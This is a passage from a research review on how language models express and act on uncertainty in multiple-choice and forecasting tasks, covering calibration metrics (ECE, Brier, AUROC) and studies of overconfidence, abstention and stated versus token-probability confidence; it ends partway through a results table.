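In a separate experiment, Yeom and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and a school science test. They trained a classifier to predict, from a model's internal state before it wrote anything, whether its answer would be correct. For the instruction-trained models, the classifier scored between 0.61 and 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. The internal state therefore often contains information about a likely error that the chosen letter does not show. That information is not necessarily doubt, because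 the classifier may have learned only which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

### Reasoning past "cannot be determined"

Reasoning in text can lead a model away from a correct refusal. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, gave seven models 31 multiple-choice questions for which the answer scored as correct was always "cannot be determined". Twenty asked for long-range forecasts, and most of the others were about invented things, such as a nonexistent scientific instrument. Another 14 questions, all sums or probability calculations, served as controls. Each model answered every question five times under each of five instructions, for 7,875 trials.

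| Instruction | Chose "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Reason without a limit | 62.1% |

Most of the decline came with the first few steps of reasoning, and further steps added little. The average drop with reasoning was 12.7 points, compared with 1.7 points on the control questions, so reasoning didn't make the models worse at everything. A better control would have included "cannot be determined" as a wrong option, to show whether reasoning steers models away from it there too.

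The effect was clear only in the three Qwen2.5 models, and the rate fell by nearly 40 points in the 14-billion-parameter version. The rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fell, but within the margin of error. Mistral-7B showed no clear effect, and Phi-3.5, the smallest model, did better when it reasoned. In a planned check that let the effect differ from question to question, the probability that reasoning did harm was 93.5%, below the 95% threshold Bogdan had set for the main test. These mixed results agree with *CLEAR*, where written reasoning had no consistent effect on GPT-5.2's wrong picks.

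The scoring is strict, because it counts every specific answer as an error. Nobody can know today whether trade within Africa will pass some threshold by 2030, but a forecaster might reasonably answer "probably not". Some models may have switched from refusing to giving their best guess. A specific answer is much harder to defend on the questions about invented things, because there is nothing to guess about.

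In Bogdan's results, the doubt and the choice appear in separate attempts, never in the same reply. A model that refuses when it answers directly but chooses an option after reasoning has probably lost its doubt while reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the reasoning step, but weaker evidence that models knowingly override their doubts.

### Committing on the strength of a data panel

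Aggarwal's share-price experiment changed the evidence in the prompt, not the amount of reasoning. The 12 models chose from a lettered menu whether to give the client a probability, search the web, or explain that the outcome was unpredictable. This resembles multiple choice with an abstention option, except that the options are actions rather than answers.

The models made a forecast 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when given two past prices, and 54.0% when given a professional-looking panel of market indicators. The rate fell to 3.5% when the panel belonged to a different asset, so the relevance of the data affected whether the models made a forecast. Their stated probabilities hardly changed, averaging 4.7 points from 50% with the question alone and 7.7 with the full panel.

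The forecasts made with the full panel were slightly less accurate than forecasting 50% every time. But the models could read the panels, since in related tests on cryptocurrency, sports and weather they were 99.9% accurate on questions whose answers were in the panel.

A second run, with 24 events, tested whether the numbers had to be real to prompt more forecasts. The models made a forecast 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a full one, and 36.8% with a full panel of invented numbers. Real indicators are nearly useless for this question too, so it isn't surprising that invented ones had a similar effect. But the result shows that the models were responding to the appearance of evidence.

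In this second run, the effect was concentrated in three Claude models. Between the short panel and the full one, the forecast rate rose from 4.2% to 62.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, from zero to 45.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from zero to 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Two other models responded weakly. Three made a forecast almost every time, whatever the panel, and four never did, though one of those four mostly returned output that the scoring program couldn't read. The pattern differed in the tests on cryptocurrency, sports and weather, where Haiku never made a forecast with the full panel and Opus did so 86.1% of the time, so susceptibility depends on the questions as well as the model.

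The models seldom acted against doubt they had just stated. When Aggarwal told them to classify the question before acting, they called it inherently unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel. Across the bare and full-panel versions, they made a forecast in only 4 of the 910 cases where they had called the question inherently unpredictable. With the full panel, the instruction cut the overall forecasting rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

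Doubt expressed as a number had much less influence. In a separate test, six open models reported having almost no predictive edge in 89% of the cases where they made a forecast. The wording of the options may explain the difference. The option to decline described the outcome as "genuinely unpredictable", so a model that had just called it unpredictable only had to repeat that description. A model that reports an edge of two points still has to work out whether that is enough to justify a forecast. GPT-5-nano may have had the same difficulty in the penalty test by Wang and colleagues.

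## Do answer options make models better or worse calibrated?

Models usually look better calibrated when they choose from a list of options than when they answer freely, mainly because they get more questions right while their confidence stays about the same. On easy questions, a list can make calibration slightly worse. When no option is correct, even a well-calibrated model can become badly overconfident.

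### Three ways to score confidence

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers usually sort a model's answers by confidence into ten groups of equal width, and larger groups count for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score compares each answer's confidence with its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

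Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better on both measures. A multiple-choice version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options. For the cough item, the score is (0.38 − 1)² + 0.33² + 0.21² + 0.08² = 0.54. An even split over four options would score 0.75, and complete certainty in a wrong option would score 2.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

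Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60% confidence. It gets four of the first five right and two of the second five. The table shows the scores for these ten answers, first with those confidence figures and then with different ones.

| Confidence in the two groups of five | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
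| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Lowering the confidence to 80% and 40% removes the calibration error, but the model is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Giving every answer 60% also produces a perfect ECE, but a user then couldn't tell which answers to check. The Brier score penalizes this. ECE also ignores direction, so a high value can mean too little confidence or too much.

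A well-calibrated model can still make forced commitments. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model with a good calibration score can make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it does. A model that reports 38% confidence and is right 38% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even if it should have declined to answer every question.

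### Option probabilities before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that large models' option probabilities were well calibrated on a range of multiple-choice tests, as long as the prompt listed the options in a suitable format. Calibration generally improved with model size, but it got worse when the researchers replaced an option with "none of the above", an answer that Tam and colleagues later found models reluctant to choose.

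OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4's option probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a set of MMLU questions before post-training, but matched it much less well afterward. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar miscalibration in a model trained on human preferences, and they corrected much of it by adjusting the temperature, which means dividing every option's score by the same number before applying the softmax. In the earlier example, a key with a score of 2.0 had a probability of 0.71 against three distractors with scores of 0. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers that to 0.48. The options keep the same ranking, so accuracy doesn't change. The success of such a simple correction suggests that post-training mostly exaggerated the model's confidence and left much of the information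 about its likely errors intact.

Later research studied post-trained models, and often their stated confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that asking such models for a confidence figure can work better than reading their token probabilities. The good calibration reported in 2022 and 2023 was therefore found in large base models assigning probabilities to a list that contains the correct answer. Most people use models in conditions that differ from these in at least one respect.

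### Free answers compared with a list

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) reports the most direct test of how answer options affect calibration. Chhikara asked nine models the same factual questions with and without options. Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before deciding, and Chhikara tested whether plausible distractors would have the same effect on models.

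Chhikara took questions from three datasets. SimpleQA, the hardest, has 4,326 short questions. The others were 2,922 questions of medium difficulty from FaVIQ and a sample from the easier TriviaQA. In one version, the model wrote its own answer. In the other, it chose from a shuffled list of the correct answer and three distractors. It stated its confidence in both. GPT-4o-mini wrote the distractors, which had to be wrong but plausible and of the same type as the correct answer, such as a date for a date. It also graded the model's answers.

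The table shows results without options and then with them. All nine models are now old.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | FaVIQ ECE | TriviaQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% → 73.4% | 0.450 → 0.037 | 0.315 → 0.036 | 0.071 → 0.083 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% → 65.4% | 0.612 → 0.165 | 0.357 → 0.062 | 0.025 → 0.048 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% → 47.4% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 0.426 → 0.161 | 0.104 → 0.065 |
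| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% → 55.8% | 0.760 → 0.239 | 0.463 → 0.139 | 0.070 → 0.026 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% → 50.3% | 0.631 → 0.285 | 0.499 → 0.218 | 0.141 → 0.079 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% → 44.6% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 0.532 → 0.267 | 0.153 → 0.101 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% → 44.0% | 0.810 → 0.361 | 0.587 → 0.282 | 0.221 → 0.113 |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 7.6% → 51.7% | 0.680 → 0.253 | 0.530 → 0.200 | 0.158 → 0.042 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% → 45.6% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 0.581 → 0.300 | 0.230 → 0.107 |

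Every model became more accurate with options, and ECE fell in 25 of the 27 comparisons. The abstract reports relative gains in accuracy of up to 460% and reductions in ECE of up to 90%. The 460% is GPT-4o-mini's gain on SimpleQA, but in the paper's results Llama 3 8B gained more, at 819%. Relative gains are not very informative when a model starts near zero and random guessing from four options would score 25%. Correcting for guessing lowers Llama 3 8B's accuracy with options from 44.0% to about 25% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to about 65%. Both are still well above the models' scores without options, so the list helped them find answers they hadn't produced without it.

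This is consistent with the evidence that distractors cause errors, because the comparisons differ. *CLEAR* and the studies of longer lists compared one list with another, both containing the correct answer, while Chhikara compared a list with no list. Adding four options to an open question gives the model three wrong answers to choose from, but it also shows the model the right one, and on hard questions the benefit is much larger than the harm.

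The harm is still visible in Chhikara's counts of questions that a model got right without options and wrong with them. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o had 137 such questions, about 9% of those it had answered correctly without options. The share was about 30% for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B. Some of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, particularly for the small models, but the distractors likely drew the models away from other correct answers.

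Options also nearly eliminated abstention. Without a list, Gemma 2 9B declined or gave an evasive answer to 33.3% of the SimpleQA questions, and Llama 3 8B to 21.2%. With a list, which contained no "I don't know", the rates were 1.8% and 0.6%. Chhikara's counts imply that Gemma, with the options, correctly answered about 46% of the questions it had previously declined. It therefore had good reason to answer some of them, so not every extra answer was a forced commitment.

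### How much of the improvement is extra doubt?

ECE can fall without any change in a model's confidence. If a model gives 100 free-form answers at 85% confidence and gets 20 right, its ECE is 0.65. If it gets 60 right when choosing from a list of options, still at 85% confidence, its ECE is 0.25. Its Brier score also improves, from 0.58 to 0.30. AUROC stays at 0.5 because the model gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence in both versions.

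Chhikara's results look much like this example. The paper's main results don't include average confidence, but we can estimate it by adding accuracy to ECE. This works if a model is overconfident at every confidence level, because its ECE is then its average confidence minus its accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA, the estimate is 0.83 without options and 0.79 with them. For GPT-4-turbo, it is 0.82 both with and without options.

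Averaged over the nine models, SimpleQA accuracy rose from 11.9% to 53.1%, while estimated confidence fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. ECE fell by 0.43, of which 0.41 came from higher accuracy and 0.02 from lower confidence. For FaVIQ, accuracy accounted for 0.26 of a 0.29 fall. These estimates are rough, because if a model was underconfident in some groups, its true average confidence was lower than the estimate, and it isn't clear how the calculation treated questions that the model declined. Even so, accuracy must account for most of the improvement.

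It is harder to say whether the alternatives made the models more careful. A model has more information when the right answer is listed, so it could reasonably become more confident. Its confidence might have stayed level because the extra information raised it and the plausible alternatives lowered it by about the same amount. A simpler explanation is that these models report confidence close to 80% whatever the format, just as Qwen3-32B kept repeating the same few numbers when it classified film reviews.

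One way to test whether alternatives help a model judge its own reliability would be to let it answer freely, show it some plausible alternatives, and ask for its confidence in the original answer. If its confidence fell mainly in its wrong answers, AUROC would rise, indicating that the alternatives had helped. Chhikara's comparison can't show this because the list of options changes the model's answers as well as its confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, for example, does use alternatives to correct a model's confidence, but the model writes them itself.

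### Where the options didn't help

GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo became less well calibrated on TriviaQA when given answer options, although their accuracy rose by five or six points. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated their confidence on questions that were already easy. The figures for GPT-4o don't fit this explanation well. With options, it got only 4.5% of the questions wrong, and since confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can't add more than 0.045 to its ECE. Its ECE was 0.083, so at least 0.038 of it, nearly half, must come from underconfidence.

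We would expect this from a model whose confidence varies less than its accuracy. Such a model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and looks best calibrated somewhere in between. With options, GPT-4o answered 73% of SimpleQA questions and 81% of FaVIQ questions correctly, which is close to its usual level of confidence, and its ECE was below 0.04 on both. Part of this low error may therefore be due to the questions happening to be at the right difficulty.

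Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a preregistered study, with methods fixed in advance. Commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. Providing answer options makes a hard question easier, so it should reduce overconfidence even if the model never compares them.

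*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is an extreme case. Every leading model tested on its 3,000 expert-level questions scored below 10% and had a calibration error above 80%, on a measure related to ECE that gives extra weight to large gaps. But the organizers had rejected any question that their screening models could answer. Models will look overconfident on a test made up of questions they get wrong, unless they can recognize that the questions are unusual. Four-fifths of the questions also have no answer options, so the result is weak evidence about multiple choice.

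Besides difficulty, the number of correct answers also matters. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that when a question had more correct answers, Llama 3.1 70B became more accurate but, by most measures, less confident. One reason may be that the model divides its probability among several good answers, or gives a different one each time, and most methods count this as doubt. Munot's decision models had a related problem because they had to share one total among several correct options.

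Chhikara found the most persistent calibration failures in questions about people. In one example, a model answered with 93% confidence that Geoffrey Hinton had won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, but the winner was Michio Sugeno. Hinton is far better known, and a bias toward famous names, which another study found in Qwen2.5-7B, could produce this kind of error.

Chhikara also looked for an effect of post-training. When given answer options, Qwen QwQ-32B, which the paper describes as trained on example answers but not on human preferences, was better calibrated than two 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on both. But QwQ-32B is four times their size, so the comparison can't show whether preference training harms calibration, as it seemed to do in GPT-4. Chhikara cites work from 2023 in which preference training preserved or even improved calibration.

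### Tempting options in medical questions

A list can also contain an option designed to look right. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 medical questions in which familiar wording suggests an answer that some detail rules out. In one, a patient on blood thinners has symptoms that suggest a brain bleed but was born without a brain. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible. Just over half of the questions included the option of seeking more information.

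The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% right, compared with an average of 66% for five physicians. The researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days so that the prompts weren't identical, and measured confidence by how consistent the answers were. Even the best models were overconfident, because they often repeated the same wrong answer. Smaller models were less accurate and more overconfident.

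All these models did worse than on ordinary clinical questions from MMLU-Pro. We can't attribute this to the tempting option alone, because the wording of the case was also misleading and the study didn't include the same cases with a weaker distractor. But the result shows that sampling consistency is a poor guide to correctness when an option attracts a model every time. By the definitions used here, most of these errors are confident mistakes rather than false certainty, since repeated sampling revealed little doubt.

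### Warnings and missing answers

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether a warning in the prompt would make models less confident. They reused the 500 questions from their answer-removed test, which come from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance-exam questions. They gave the models each question four times, once without a warning and three times with different warnings. These ranged from a note that some clinical details might be missing to a statement that the information might not support a fully certain diagnosis, with advice to answer cautiously if uncertain.

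They also measured unsafe confident errors as a share of all answers, with a threshold of about 0.8. The table shows results without a warning, then with the strongest warning.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE | Unsafe confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.040 → 0.048 | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.119 → 0.079 | 18.0% → 13.0% |
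| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.193 → 0.176 | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.171 → 0.148 | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.489 → 0.473 | 49.8% → 49.2% |

GPT-5 was only about four points more accurate than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o made five times as many confident errors. The confidence threshold somewhat exaggerates the gap in confident errors, because GPT-5's average confidence was very close to it.

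With the warnings, average confidence barely changed, but GPT-4o-mini's confident errors fell by about a third and GPT-4o's by more than a quarter. Tahermazandarani and colleagues' conclusion that the warnings had no meaningful effect on confidence is therefore too sweeping for these two models. It is also debatable whether the models should have reacted, since the warnings said that information might be missing but the researchers hadn't removed any. GPT-5 was already well calibrated, so a large drop in confidence would have made its calibration worse.

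The answer-removed test is much harder. GPT-5's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.60, GPT-4o's from 0.12 to 0.49 and Mistral-7B's from 0.49 to 0.76. GPT-5's average confidence fell by about 12 points, but its accuracy, measured here as how often it chose "insufficient information", fell much further. GPT-4o's confidence fell by less than five points, and the two small open models became more confident.

A model can be almost perfectly calibrated on an ordinary exam but badly miscalibrated on the same questions when the right answer is removed. Its confidence seems to depend on the assumption that one of the options is correct. Measuring confidence by option probabilities wouldn't have solved the problem for GPT-4o, whose chosen options had an average probability of 0.88 even when the right answer was missing.

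The measures also give different answers about which model did worst. GPT-5 had a higher ECE than GPT-4o (0.60 against 0.49) but far fewer unsafe confident errors (18.6% against 42.8%). GPT-5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.50, which is less than its ECE, so part of its ECE must come from correct answers with too little confidence. GPT-5 may sometimes have chosen "insufficient information" and then stated a low confidence to indicate that it was unsure of the diagnosis. ECE would count this sensible reply as a calibration error.

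LLaMA-3-8B's results need particular care because the paper reports wrong answers on 79.8% of the questions but confident wrong answers on 82.8%, which is impossible.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

A model can also be more confident in a correct answer than its reasoning justifies. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialty training. The study used 1,552 four-option questions from eight years and measured confidence by option probability. The table shows the results for 2018–2024, with the multiple-choice version of the Brier score.

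| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.6% | 0.99 | 0.234 | 0.472 | 0.79 |
| MedGemma-27B | 72.9% | 0.94 | 0.214 | 0.469 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.2% | 0.97 | 0.221 | 0.464 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6% | 0.91 | 0.297 | 0.650 | 0.75 |

All four models were heavily overconfident, even though every question came with a list of options. Qwen3-8B answered most questions correctly, but its Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.75 it would have received for giving every option equal probability. The models did at least as well on the 2025 exam, which took place after their release, so memorized questions don't explain the results.

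MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training. Over all eight exams, that training lowered ECE by 0.026, but AUROC hardly changed and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. MedGemma was less confident overall, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A hospital that compared the two models only by ECE would be misled.

An AUROC of about 0.8 is still useful, but models can't benefit from it on this exam. A right answer earns three points and a wrong one loses one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Even in the tenth of answers they were least sure of, the models were correct 30–45% of the time, so they were right to answer every question. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one earned, they would do better to leave that tenth blank.

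The researchers also asked each model to give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting every option in 108 questions that had a doctor's published commentary. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared these reasons with the doctor's. Qwen3-8B had rejected at least one wrong option for a bad reason in 38% of the questions it answered correctly. The figure was 19% for Qwen3-14B, 15% for MedGemma and 13% for Gemma.

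One question describes a former smoker with lung disease whose fingertips have recently become swollen, a sign called clubbing. MedGemma chose the correct answer, lung cancer, but rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that it doesn't usually cause clubbing, though it is a classic cause. In the commentary, the doctor rejects the other conditions because they wouldn't cause clubbing so suddenly. If the case had described a slow onset, the same error could have led MedGemma to the wrong answer.

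The models were about as confident in these answers as in correct answers with sound reasons. The difference in average option probability was between −0.004 and +0.020, and the confidence they stated alongside their reasons didn't distinguish the two groups either. The unsound reasons are false beliefs rather than false certainty, but because of them, high confidence in the correct option is poor evidence that the model has properly ruled out the others.

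The percentages are probably too high. No doctor checked the judging model, and on one question it marked three of the four models' reasons as wrong even though they agreed with the doctor's. Each percentage is also based on only 60 to 79 correct answers. The comparison of confidence is further limited because the option probabilities came from a separate run in which the models gave only an option number. Asking for reasons changed some of the answers and lowered Gemma's accuracy on these questions from 77% to 62%. Average confidence was also as high as 0.99, which left little room for a difference to appear.

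## Does stated confidence show how uncertain a model is?

Stated confidence is only a rough guide to how uncertain a model is. Models tend to state slightly higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, but in models that answer without reasoning first, option probabilities separate the two much better. Stated confidence is more closely related to whether a model keeps its answer when it can withdraw it. For some wrong answers, no measure shows any doubt.

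### When the readings disagree

The table shows four invented sets of readings for a model that picks A on the cough item.

| Stated confidence | Option probability of A | Share of repeated answers that are A | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.40 | 41% | False certainty |
| 95% | 0.98 | 55% | False certainty, typical of a model that reasons first |
| 95% | 0.98 | 98% | No sign of doubt; a confident mistake if A is wrong |
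| 45% | 0.98 | 98% | Possible underconfidence |

If a model states 95% confidence in A but picks another option more often over repeated attempts, its behaviour contradicts its stated confidence. When a model reasons in text before answering, its option probabilities may not show this uncertainty, because each attempt can put nearly all the probability on one letter, but the letter can differ between attempts. Generating the whole reply several times, including the reasoning, reveals the uncertainty.

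A gap between a model's stated confidence and the probability it gives its answer means little unless both describe the same answer under the same prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the probability of the answer's text after different prompts. Across five small open models, the average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. A researcher who used the first figure would find false certainty almost everywhere. The problem was much smaller when the models answered with a letter, and the choice of prompt then never changed whether stated confidence or probability was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

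### Medical questions

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability on 2,522 questions from MedQA. In 2024, they asked nine models for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen letter, without rescaling it over the options. The table gives the AUROC for each measure, where 0.5 is chance.

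| Model | Stated confidence | Probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The probability of the letter did better than stated confidence for every model. Stated confidence was barely better than chance for several models, partly because it hardly varied. The models nearly always gave multiples of five above 80. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites similar results for models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

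The difference matters for anyone deciding which answers to check. When Bentegeac and colleagues split Llama 3.1 70B's answers at the best cut-off for letter probability, 96% of the answers above it were correct, compared with 59% of those below. When they used stated confidence instead, the figures were 82% and 58%, and 72% of the model's errors were above the cut-off. They chose the cut-offs using the same questions they tested them on, so both measures would probably do slightly worse on new questions.

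However, letter probabilities were also too high. The best cut-off for GPT-4o was 100% after rounding, so a probability of 0.97 was a warning sign for this model. Someone who compared this probability with a stated confidence of 95% would see no conflict. Checking how often the model is right at a given probability is therefore safer than assuming the probability matches its accuracy.

GPT-4o's stated confidence added little, as measured by Brier score. The model scored 0.10 with stated confidence and 0.09 with letter probability. It answered 89% of the questions correctly, so it would also have scored about 0.10 by reporting 89% confidence every time.

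Harder questions provide clearer evidence of false certainty. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, five small open models answered only 16–29% of the ten-option MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Their stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their option probabilities. The worst failures came when a model's accuracy was low and its probability was spread over several options, which is when a warning would be most useful. On four easier tests, neither stated confidence nor option probabilities were consistently better calibrated. Option probabilities could also be misleading on the hard questions. Gemma 3 4B's had an expected calibration error of 0.50.

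### Willingness to stand by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether stated confidence reflects a model's willingness to commit to its answer. In the first phase, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, either from 0 to 100 or on a ten-step scale in words. A similar word scale in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) runs from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second phase, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". The prompt in the first phase didn't mention this choice.

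Four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B) answered without reasoning on a four-option version of SimpleQA and a science and mathematics subset of MMLU-Pro. Four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B in its reasoning mode) took the same tests and two harder ones, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, where they wrote their own answers.

Kumaran calculated how well confidence predicted the model's later choice and how well it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating scale, the AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness, which is a large gap. For option probabilities, the gap was close to zero.

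An honest but noisy estimate of correctness could still predict a model's choice to answer or withhold better than it predicts correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, for example, its stated confidence would predict that choice perfectly and correctness only moderately. To test this explanation, Kumaran took the models that answered without reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that their option probabilities could predict. If the remainder were only noise, it would predict nothing. It still predicted the later choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). In the reverse test, Kumaran removed the part of the option probabilities that stated confidence could predict, and the remainder predicted both the choice (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

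This is good evidence that stated confidence reflects something besides an estimate of correctness, but the design doesn't quite show that it is readiness to commit. The rating and the later choice both required the model to judge an answer it had already given, while the option probabilities were measured as it answered. The rating and the choice may give similar results mainly because the two tasks are similar.

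Whether a model withheld an answer was only loosely related to whether the answer was correct. Every model withheld more wrong answers than right ones on every test, but among those that didn't reason, the difference was only 3 to 22 percentage points. These models withheld anywhere from 6% to 83% of their answers. A model can therefore commit more often when its stated confidence is higher and still commit far too often overall, as GPT-5-nano did when Wang, Zhou and colleagues penalized errors heavily.

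The gap was just as large in the reasoning models, but option probabilities were no longer the better predictor of correctness. Stated confidence predicted it better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two, probably because a reasoning model has usually reached its answer before it writes the letter of an option. The medical results for GPT-4o and the other older models are therefore not a reliable guide to today's reasoning models.

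### High confidence in several rival answers

A model's stated confidence levels can also contradict each other. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, by Victor Wang and Elias Stengel-Eskin (2025), attributes much overconfidence to suggestibility, a tendency to accept whatever claim the prompt contains when the model has little information about the subject. A model with little information about when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born may give 60% confidence to 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990.

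Suppose we ask a model about each diagnosis for the cough item in a separate conversation, and it reports the confidence shown here. Only one diagnosis can be the most likely cause, so the figures should add up to no more than 1. They add up to 3.0, so we correct them by dividing each one by 3.0.

| Answer shown alone | Stated confidence | Divided by 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-infectious cough | 0.9 | 0.30 |
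| Asthma | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Postnasal drip | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Acid reflux | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The 0.9 suggests near-certainty, but it counts as false certainty because the same model also assigned 0.8 to asthma. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that the separate figures aren't strictly irrational, since each prompt contains different information and a model may treat the mere mention of a claim as evidence for it. But a user who saw only the 0.9 would be misled.

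*Same Answer, Different Confidence* suggests that stated confidence mainly reflects how plausible an answer looks. When models were given an answer and asked for a confidence figure, their confidence was only 5.6 percentage points higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones. They could reject absurd answers, giving an average of 18% to answers taken from unrelated questions. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different task, describing stated confidence as a yes-or-no check on whether an answer looks plausible.

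Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested their explanation with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, collecting ten candidate answers to each. The model's total confidence tended to be higher on questions it had answered wrongly, as expected if the model is suggestible. Many correctly answered questions also had totals above 1, perhaps because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

Their full method works without an exam writer's distractors. The model produces its own alternatives, and a small language-comparison program reduces the weight of any that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer:

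adjusted confidence = confidence in the answer ÷ the larger of 1 and (confidence in the answer + weighted confidence in the alternatives)

Because the minimum is 1, the method never raises confidence, so low confidence in every answer still shows that the model rejects them all.

The last step averages the adjusted figure with sampling consistency. If post-infectious cough appears in three of five samples, its final confidence is the average of 0.30 and 0.60, or 0.45. The two parts provide different information. Qwen3-8B gave its highest rating to the answer it was most likely to write on only 592 of the 1,000 trivia questions.

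In the main tests, "confidence" was the probability the model gave to "yes" relative to "no" when judging an answer, not a number it wrote. The table shows ECE (lower is better), then AUROC. The first four models answered questions from TriviaQA and the last two from SimpleQA.

| Model | Unadjusted confidence | Sampling consistency | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
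| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
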